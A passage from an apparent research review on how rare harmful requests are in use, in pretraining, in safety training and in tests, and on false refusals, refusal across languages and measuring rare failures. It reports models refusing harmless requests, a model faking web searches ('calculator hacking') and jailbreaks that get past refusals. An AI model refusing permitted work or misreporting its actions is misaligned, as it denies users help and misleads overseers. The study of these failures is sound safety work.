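- With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at 90%, but 15 of them later fell back to the shortcut.

Chou and Hoang did not test rebalancing methods, so their experiment is a reason to check the effect of balancing rather than to avoid balancing.

### What scale, more examples and rebalancing change

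A larger model can keep features with lower utility. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how frequent a fact must be for a model to learn it. They trained models of several sizes on web text mixed with invented biographies. The minimum frequency fell roughly in proportion to 1/M^1.15, where M is the model's size, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Below the minimum, more training barely helped. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies after training on each about 3,000 times, because the biographies made up only 20% of its data.

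Besides increasing scale, changing how a model is trained can reduce competition. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that models learned rare classes more effectively with Muon, an algorithm for updating a model during training, than with the widely used Adam. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminated forgetting in models learning a new task after pretraining by also training each model on text it had generated. This did not work for models that were already close to full capacity, which had to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

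Adding rare examples directly raises the utility of a feature, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than using a larger model. The frequency of each fact matters, not the size of the collection. When a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, Gu and colleagues kept only 56% of them and repeated these more often, without increasing the biographies' total share of the data. Accuracy rose to about 40%, but it was nearly zero when they kept 62.5%. In another test, they added short versions of real biographies that gave only the name, birth date and occupation. When these came to 30% of the length of the originals, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

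Rebalancing changes how much each group counts in training. A developer can drop examples from the larger groups, draw examples from the smaller groups more often, or multiply the loss on those examples. According to a review in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), one study of models large enough to fit all their training data found that dropping majority examples reduced errors on the minority, but giving the minority more weight did not. This is probably because the loss on an example the model already fits is close to zero, so multiplying it changes little. Later work found the two approaches competitive on common benchmarks. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger models generally did better on their worst group when developers also used suitable pretraining and balanced the classes, but could do worse otherwise.

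Rebalancing sometimes works without retraining the whole model. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of a trained network on held-out data. This greatly improved worst-group accuracy when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the original data, but not when the balance was the same. The method relies on the network having already learned features for the intended rule but giving too much weight to the shortcut. It could not fix the width-two network in the earlier example, because that network never kept the rare task's feature.

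Developers often don't know which examples belong to a rare group. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) considers giving more weight to examples with a high loss, since models learn rare skills later. But random noise is also rare and also has a high loss, so the method would give more weight to noise too.

Even when the groups are known, rebalancing can move errors around without reducing them. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting changed the overall accuracy of six types of classifier by less than 0.1 points, but it changed how many positive cases they missed in each group. For one decision tree, reweighting turned a difference of 0.3 points between two groups into a difference of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

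## In what senses are harmful requests rare?

Developers can make a rare kind of example common by adding more of it to the training data, and they do this with harmful requests. A model may therefore have trained on many examples of a request that users hardly ever make. "Rare" can mean at least four things here:

- Rare in use: few users make the request.
- Rare as a topic in pretraining: little of the pretraining text is about the subject.
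- Rare in safety training: that stage includes few requests of this kind.
- Rare in wording or language: the phrasing or language is uncommon in the training text, whatever the subject.

The table shows how these can diverge. The entries are plausible guesses, not measurements.

| Request | In use | Topic in pretraining | In safety training | Wording or language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a pipe bomb, in plain English | Rare | Common | Common | Common |
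| How to defraud users of a brand-new payment app, in plain English | Rare | Rare | Rare | Common |
| How to treat a burn, in Hausa | Rare | Rare in Hausa | Rare | Rare |

The only request that is rare in every column is the harmless one.

### Users, conversations and messages

AI labs publish few figures on what users ask for, and most of these cover sensitive conversations rather than harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common such conversations are on ChatGPT, both as a share of users and as a share of messages.

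| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A user counts after one such message in a week, so the share of users is higher than the share of messages. If users who show signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

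At rates this low, a detector's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector finds 99 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It flags about 1,100 messages in total, so the measured rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) counted conversations instead. Based on 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions in December 2025, it estimated that about 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Neither this figure nor OpenAI's gives the share of requests that a model should refuse, since someone with suicidal thoughts, for example, usually needs a careful answer rather than a refusal.

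Public collections of chats give higher rates because the detectors used on them flag a much wider range of content. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from websites where people tried out and compared chatbots in 2023. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. They compared these with WildChat, a set of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs.

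| Collection | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.65% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | User messages flagged by that filter or a list of hostile phrases | 4.96% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | Conversations flagged by either | 6.82% |
| WildChat | User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation filter | 6.05% |
| ShareChat | User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.9% |
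| ShareChat | User messages flagged by Detoxify, another detector | 4.1% |

These figures are rough guides to the number of harmful requests. A moderation filter detects content such as sex, hate and violence, so it may miss a polite request for help with a crime and flag a crude but harmless story. About seven in ten of the messages it flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M were sexual. The list of hostile phrases also matches insults aimed at the chatbot, which aren't requests.

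The rate also depends on who uses a chatbot. Zeng and colleagues looked at how often the filter flagged harassment or hate in a user's first message, before the chatbot had answered. After they removed repeated openings, the highest rate for any chatbot was still about 15 times the lowest. They warn against treating their figures as rates for chatbots in general, since many people came to these sites to test the models. ShareChat may instead understate the rate, because people are unlikely to publish chats that could get them into trouble.

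Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* listed 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and the company listed 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts, and the number of bans also depends on how well it detects violations and on rules unrelated to harmful requests, such as which countries it serves. The increase therefore doesn't mean that harmful requests became eight times as common.

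### Harmful topics in pretraining text

No one appears to have published a figure for how much of a frontier model's pretraining text concerns harmful topics. A topic can be common in that text even if users rarely ask about it. For example, news reports, crime novels and toxicology textbooks discuss poisoning, though few give usable instructions. A count of the word "poison" in an open corpus would therefore be a poor guide to how many poisoning instructions a model was trained on.

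Developers also remove some of this text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company used its moderation filter and other classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors, out of the training data. It doesn't report how much was removed or remained. Counts from an unfiltered web corpus could greatly overstate how often a model trained on filtered data has seen a harmful topic.

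### The makeup of safety-training data

In safety training, the developer chooses how common harmful requests are. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes one mixture of 2,000 prompts: 600 harmful, 700 harmless and ordinary, and 700 harmless but ambiguously worded. Harmful prompts make up 30% of this mixture, about ten times the share of flagged messages in ShareChat. Harmless requests that look suspicious are probably also much more common than in real use. These percentages apply to only one stage of training, which is tiny compared with pretraining.

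Developers often aim to cover many kinds of harm rather than match how often users ask about each. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the safety data for an open model with 65 billion parameters. Six annotators wrote about 1,200 prompts to cover eight types of attack and more than 120 categories of harm, or roughly ten prompts per category. The developers also added public datasets, including one with 1,960 English prompts. If annotators spread their prompts evenly over the categories, kinds of request that users rarely make get as many examples as common ones. But ten prompts can't cover every request within a category, so a particular request may still be new to the model.

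### Unusual languages and wording

The review *SafetyPrompts* (2024) found that open safety datasets are mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were entirely in English. In ShareChat, English accounted for 61.8% of conversations, Japanese for 18.0% and each other language for less than 3%. The 78.5% is a share of datasets and the 61.8% is a share of conversations, so the difference between them does not measure how underrepresented other languages are in safety datasets.

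A dataset that lists a language may contain little good material in that language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets and found that claims about a whole dataset often did not hold for the individual language. A harmful request may therefore be rare in safety training when it is written in Hausa, even if the same request is common in English.

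Strangely worded requests can still be common, because many users copy one another's jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Zeng and colleagues found 6,403 messages with typical jailbreak phrases in the LMSYS data, but only 2,199 different texts, and one template appeared 191 times. Among all flagged messages, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier one. A widely copied jailbreak may therefore appear word for word more often than most polite questions, despite its strange wording. Developers can also easily collect it and add it to safety training.

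### How safety tests differ from real traffic

Most safety tests are designed to find failures, so they contain a far higher proportion of harmful requests than real traffic, and a different mix of them. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, for example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with ten prompts from each of 14 categories of harm, then added prompts from real chats but limited the number per category so that the most frequent kinds would not dominate.

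Tests also contain more attempts to trick the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing an open-weight model on 100 conversations per category of harm, about half of them adversarial. In the LMSYS data, only 0.43% of user messages contained typical jailbreak phrases. Tests also differ in wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain an unusually high number of openly alarming words and phrases.

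A test made of real chats is unrepresentative if the evaluator picks the most extreme ones. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* used conversations from WildChat, but only the 200 with the highest moderation scores in each category. By GPT-5, the company's models were almost perfect on its standard test, so it switched to harder and longer conversations modelled on real use of its products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses tests of this kind and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

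A random sample of real conversations is better for estimating how often failures occur in use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message. They had the new model write the next answer, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. After release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real answers. The table compares those results for GPT-5.4 with its results on "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had led models to misbehave.

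| Disallowed content | Answers per 100,000 in real use | Unsafe answers to challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% |

For violence, the failure rate on the test's challenging prompts was over 1,200 times the rate in real use. Sexual content was the most common failure in real use but not on the test. Wrongdoing and extremism are the most worrying categories, because there were no failures in either on the test but some in real use.

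The simulation was also better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the prompts. But across all 20 behaviours, its estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The sample also left out temporary chats, which some people may prefer for requests they want to hide, as well as business accounts and chats with attachments.

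Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell the two apart, it classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The traditional tests covered scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics, so the figure for sets of harmful requests may differ.

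Outside researchers can use old public chats instead, with less accurate results. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and used the answers to estimate how often failures occur in real use. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate very rare failures from common ones, but not to rank failures with similar rates. The errors were much larger for behaviour involving tool use or long tasks, which few WildChat conversations include.

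### A rare request or a rare harmful answer?

The rates in real use count answers, so they don't show how many users asked for harmful content. The two are related as follows:

Rate of harmful answers = Σ (share of requests of each kind × chance of a harmful answer to that kind)

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests ask for violent content, and the model gives a harmful answer to 10% of them, or 10 requests. If it also gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 of the other 99,900 requests, that adds about 10 more. About half of the harmful answers then come from a rare kind of request that the model handles badly, and the rest come from ordinary requests that it nearly always handles well.

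Only the failures on violent requests could show up as a frequency gap. An evaluator can find those failures by writing a few hundred violent requests, but this would not reveal failures on ordinary requests. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". This happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers, more than twice as often as disallowed violent content. A test of only harmful requests would probably have missed it.

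## Do rare harmful requests behave like other rare inputs?

If refusal works like other learned behaviour, a model should refuse a harmful request less reliably when its safety training included few similar ones. The logistic regression used for frequency gaps can express this hypothesis:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(n + 1) + terms for harm and topic

Here p is the probability that the model refuses a harmful request, and n is the number of similar requests in its safety training. The hypothesis is that b is positive, but no one appears to have published an estimate of it. Few developers release their safety data, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which requests are similar. The existing evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns harmless requests.

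### Four kinds of request

Under the intended rule, a model refuses a request because of what the user is asking for. A model could instead learn to refuse requests that look like the harmful ones in its safety training, such as those containing the same alarming words. The two rules agree on most requests but disagree in two of the four cases below.

| | Looks like a typical harmful request | Does not look like one |
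|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Both rules refuse | Only the intended rule refuses |
| Harmless content | Only the shortcut refuses | Both rules answer |

An evaluator who measures only one of the two conflicting cases can mistake general caution for a shortcut. The next table shows invented refusal rates for three models.

| | Harmful, typical | Harmful, untypical | Harmless, looks harmful | Harmless, ordinary | Effect of appearance |
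|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| Model B | 99% | 97% | 20% | 10% | 6 points |
| Model C | 98% | 60% | 46% | 2% | 41 points |

The last column is the average difference in refusals between requests that look harmful and requests with the same content that don't. Models B and C both refuse many harmless requests that look harmful. Model B is cautious with all requests, while Model C relies heavily on appearance and fails to refuse many harmful requests that look unusual.

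### Harmless requests that look harmful

Researchers can study false refusals safely, because the requests are harmless and a failure is only an unhelpful answer. Röttger and colleagues published an early test for false refusals, XSTest, in 2024. Its safe questions resemble harmful ones in wording but not in meaning. OKTest, from the same year, is similar.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used both tests to find out which part of a safety-training example causes false refusals. In such data, the response to a harmful request typically begins with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explains the problem. Kim and Kim trained four pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the responses. The table shows how often two of the models then answered harmful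 and harmless requests. Partial refusals of harmless requests did not count as answers.

| Model | Training responses to harmful requests | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
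| Mistral-7B | Statement and explanation | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement only | 5% | 1% | 56% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Explanation only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |

After training on both parts, the Llama model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on explanations alone, it gave instructions. Explanations that named the requested action further raised the share of harmless requests answered, to 80% on XSTest for Llama and 83% for Mistral. But they also led Mistral to answer 8% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct.

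Dropping the stock statement may have helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just have made them less inclined to refuse. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z is the inverse normal function, as in the formula for accuracy on the line. On AdvBench and XSTest, d′ rises from about 1.8 to 2.6 for Llama but only from 2.3 to 2.4 for Mistral. Mistral's improvement may therefore come mostly from a lower tendency to refuse. These values are rough, because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in the refusal rate when a model refuses nearly every harmful request.

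AdvBench mainly covers typical harmful requests, which are worded in openly alarming ways. Kim and Kim also ran four tests with jailbreaks and other varied harmful requests. The Llama model complied with 20% of these requests after training on explanations alone and 21% after training on both the explanations and the statement, so dropping the statement did not seem to make the model less safe on these tests.

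### Planting a risky word

Kim and Kim ran two further experiments with the Llama model to examine why the stock statement matters. In the first, they began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, and the model answered only 44% of the XSTest questions, compared with 71% without the phrase. In the second, they used 15 different refusal statements instead of one, and the model answered 55%, up from 39%. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from repeating a fixed opening, whatever it means.

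The second experiment resembles the planted shortcuts described earlier. The 256 harmful requests each contained one of five risky words, with about 51 requests per word. For each model, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to the responses for one word, then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. The table gives the share of these questions that the models answered. The third column averages the four models whose refusal statements were added for a different word.

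| Word in the harmless question | No refusal statements | Statements for another word | Statements for this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

The last two columns differ by only three to eight questions per word, but all five differences are in the same direction. Because the training requests stayed the same, this is good evidence that the model had linked refusal to particular words. "Money" is a partial exception. Answers to the "money" questions fell by 18 points even when the refusal statements were paired with another word, so most of that drop had some other cause.

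*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a link can form in reasoning models. The researchers rewarded a model for safe answers and tracked its false refusals. Between about steps 40 and 100 of training, false refusals kept rising even though the reward was already close to its maximum. After that, the updates became too weak to change the model much. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to rely on words such as "exploit", which are common in safety data but also appear in harmless requests.

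Safety data with few harmless uses of risky words would also lack the conflicting examples that helped some of Chou and Hoang's models stop relying on a shortcut. Liu and colleagues added harmless requests that contained the risky words, changed the training objective, and reported over 58% fewer false refusals. That figure is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the added requests contributed.

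### False refusals in recent commercial models

The models in these experiments are small, and recent commercial models refuse far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The harmless requests concern sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. The table compares the models on their own with the same models on Claude.ai, where a system prompt gives them standing instructions.

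| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: alone | On Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: alone | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For every model, the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests and also increased false refusals. Each model's training was the same with and without the prompt, so a difference in refusal rates need not come from how often a model saw similar requests.

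Models can still refuse harder harmless requests. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a medical student preparing a presentation who asked for the common symptoms of chemical exposure. Opus 4.6 answered, but the earlier Sonnet 4.5 refused. One of its stated reasons was that the detailed background seemed designed to make the request look legitimate. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the example suggests that a whole scenario can look harmful, not just a word.

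### Refusal across languages

Translation keeps the content of a request roughly the same while changing how much similar text a model has seen. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of this kind by public institutes from several countries and the European Union. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

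The average was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other; the report doesn't identify which is which. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, within about 10 to 15% of it. The order did not simply follow how common the languages are. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese scored below English even though they are common online. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Cantonese, where the institutes tested fewer kinds of request, cases where only the Cantonese answer was acceptable were as common as cases where only the English answer was.

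These results come from a single run with few annotators per language. Automatic grading would have added errors, because the judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) report a larger gap in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

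| Share of web text | Number of languages | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 10 | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 7 | 78.9% |
| Less than 0.1% | 6 | 43.9% |

Refusals of harmful requests fell by 9 percentage points between the first two language groups and by 35 between the last two. From the most to the least common languages, they fell by 24 points for Gemma and 57 for Qwen. In the least common languages, the models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests, so they still distinguished to some extent between harmful and harmless requests.

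Aziz and colleagues then examined whether the models failed to detect the harm or detected it but didn't act on it. They used the models' internal values in common languages to derive a score for how harmful a request is. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower on average in the least common languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refused. Many failures therefore can't be due to a complete lack of information about harm. Calderon and colleagues found something similar for facts that a model has stored but fails to recall.

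Rare languages can also increase refusals. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. These numbers are tiny, since 2% is only eight refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

There is less evidence on how newer models handle harmful requests in rare languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine language set-ups, but the main comparisons involved Spanish and Chinese, both common online. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 combine seven languages, four from the most common group in the table above and three from the middle one, so even a large gap in the least common languages would not appear in the figures.

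### Can models predict their own refusals?

If models could predict when they would fail to refuse, developers might find weak areas without knowing the training data. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then made the requests in a new conversation. The requests covered ten topics and five levels of harm, and each came in three wordings. The table shows how often the predictions were right, grouped by how often the model refused the request.

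| Actual refusals | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Most of the drop in the middle rows is unavoidable. If a model refuses one wording in three, a prediction that ignores the wording can be right at most two-thirds of the time. With three wordings, the refusal rate can normally only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so Gondil could hardly have found requests with rates between 40% and 60%. Finding almost none therefore does little to support Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely undecided.

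The overall accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the models' responses to many requests were easy to predict. Models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones. If they also answered every request safer than borderline and refused every clearly harmful one, predicting refusal for only the top two levels of harm would be right about 93% of the time.

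Gondil suggests that models predict best on topics that their safety training emphasises, such as hate speech. The two Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech, but it was GPT-5.2's worst topic, at 82.2%. Gondil did not count training examples, so we can't tell whether either result depends on how common the topic was in training. Confidence did not reliably indicate errors, since GPT-5.2 gave the highest possible confidence in 80% of its wrong predictions.

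### Does rarity in safety training predict failure?

We would have strong evidence that rare harmful requests behave like other rare inputs if models refused less often where safety training had fewer similar examples, even among requests with the same harm and topic. The most direct evidence is in *Mood Matters*, where Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that refusal varied with the phrasing of harmful requests and that more diverse training data reduced this variation.

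The language results also fit the hypothesis, but they have another possible explanation. Languages that are rare on the web are usually rare in both pretraining and safety data. A model may fail to refuse in such a language because its training data contained few refusals in that language, or because its general ability in the language is poor.

Some failures seem to have little to do with rarity. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave safe responses to harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs, a familiar topic. Anthropic explains that the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then add practical detail meant to reduce harm, and that the grading was deliberately strict. A conflict between refusing and keeping people safe would explain this better than a lack of training examples, although Anthropic doesn't say how many training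 examples involved drugs.

### How harmful requests differ from other rare inputs

Developers oversample harmful requests in safety training, so even exact counts of how often users make a request might predict little about whether the model refuses it. The hypothesis can still hold for kinds of harmful request that developers didn't think to include.

People who want a harmful answer may look for inputs on which a model fails, so a failure can make a rare harmful request more common. This doesn't happen with a rare bird that a classifier misidentifies. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of harmful request that makes up one in a million requests. This adds only 0.0001 percentage points to its average failure rate, but a person who finds the weakness can use it repeatedly, so accuracy on the worst group is often more informative than an average weighted by frequency.

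People deliberately search for requests that get past a model's refusals, which also distorts the evidence. A collection of unusual requests found this way will show a high failure rate because people kept the ones that worked. Developers add widely known attacks to safety training, so the attacks that still work tend to be less common. Rarity and failure could then be correlated even if models handle most unusual harmful requests correctly.

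In a test of facts or birds, all errors usually count equally. For refusals, their costs differ. If P is the probability that a request is harmful, refusing costs less on average than answering when:

P > cost of a false refusal / (cost of a false refusal + cost of a harmful answer)

If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the model should refuse whenever P is above 1%. A model that is unsure about an unfamiliar request might then refuse it more readily than a familiar one, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This could partly explain why GPT-4o refused more often in Swahili and Zulu, though *HealMed* did not test this explanation.

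Refusal rates on a single topic may reflect the developer's priorities as well as what the model has learned. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity filters around Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, so they are more likely to block requests than the filters around Opus 5. In tests of its coding tool, Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless ones.

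Finally, a model may not know enough to give a harmful answer to a rare request:

Chance of a harmful answer = chance of not refusing × chance that the answer is useful for harm

Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of common harmful requests, and 80% of those answers would be useful. It fails to refuse 30% of rare ones, but only 20% of those answers would be useful. The chance of a harmful answer is 8% for common requests and 6% for rare ones, even though refusal is much less reliable on the rare ones. Vij and colleagues saw more invented or meaningless text in the less common languages, so some missed refusals there may have done little harm. The same weakness in refusal could be more dangerous in a more capable model.

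### Missing comparisons

The most useful experiment still to be done would vary pretraining and safety training separately. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* calls for such comparisons across languages. Researchers could train four versions of a model and test them on the same translated requests. The table shows how reliably each version is predicted to refuse under two explanations.

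| Ordinary text in the language | Safety examples in the language | If safety examples matter most | If general understanding matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | Many | Reliable | Reliable |
| Much | Few | Less reliable | Reliable |
| Little | Many | Reliable | Less reliable |
| Little | Few | Less reliable | Less reliable |

Existing tests mostly compare languages like those in the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same result. Testing languages like those in the middle rows would distinguish the two explanations.

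A similar experiment could use a single language. Researchers would train a model on zero, 10, 100 or 1,000 safety examples of each kind, choosing the number for each kind at random and keeping the total amount of safety data constant. To avoid harmful material, they could teach the model to decline harmless topics, such as questions about cheese. They would also need to test similar questions that the model should answer, because a general increase in refusals could otherwise look like better learning.

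For existing models, researchers could count how many requests in open safety datasets resemble each test request and compare those counts with refusal rates. They would have to choose the test requests before seeing which ones fail, match them for topic and severity, and record whether any answers were useful for harm. Without that record, they could mistake a model's ignorance in rare cases for a danger.

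## How can very rare failures be measured?

A model that passes all 1,000 trials of a safety test may still fail thousands of times in use. If the trials are independent, the result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million similar requests would lead to 30,000 failures.

### The rule of three

If every trial has the same chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

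(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who read of an operation with no recorded complications. The formula gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using 3/n as the frequency of a drug's side effect can overstate how common the side effect is.

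AI developers also publish test results with no observed failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded work in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, its true misgrading rate could still be as high as 0.11%.

The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a model has no failures in 1,000 trials, which gives a limit of 0.3%, but 2% of users' requests are in a language the test left out, and the model fails on half of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 1%, more than three times the limit. Adding trials in the tested languages would lower the limit and make it more misleading. The limit is also too low if graders miss failures, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how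 thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that they found none. If a grader notices only half of all failures, the limit for 1,000 trials doubles to 0.6%.

Ordinary testing also needs many more trials as failures become rarer. Setting an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes three million trials without a failure. Measuring a failure rate p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p trials, or 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion failure.

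### Rare inputs and rare answers

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. A failure rate of one in 100,000 could mean that one request in 100,000 always fails, or that every request fails once in 100,000 attempts. A test with one answer per request can't distinguish these cases.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on the same 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Each model first gave one answer per request, always choosing its most likely next token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

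| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

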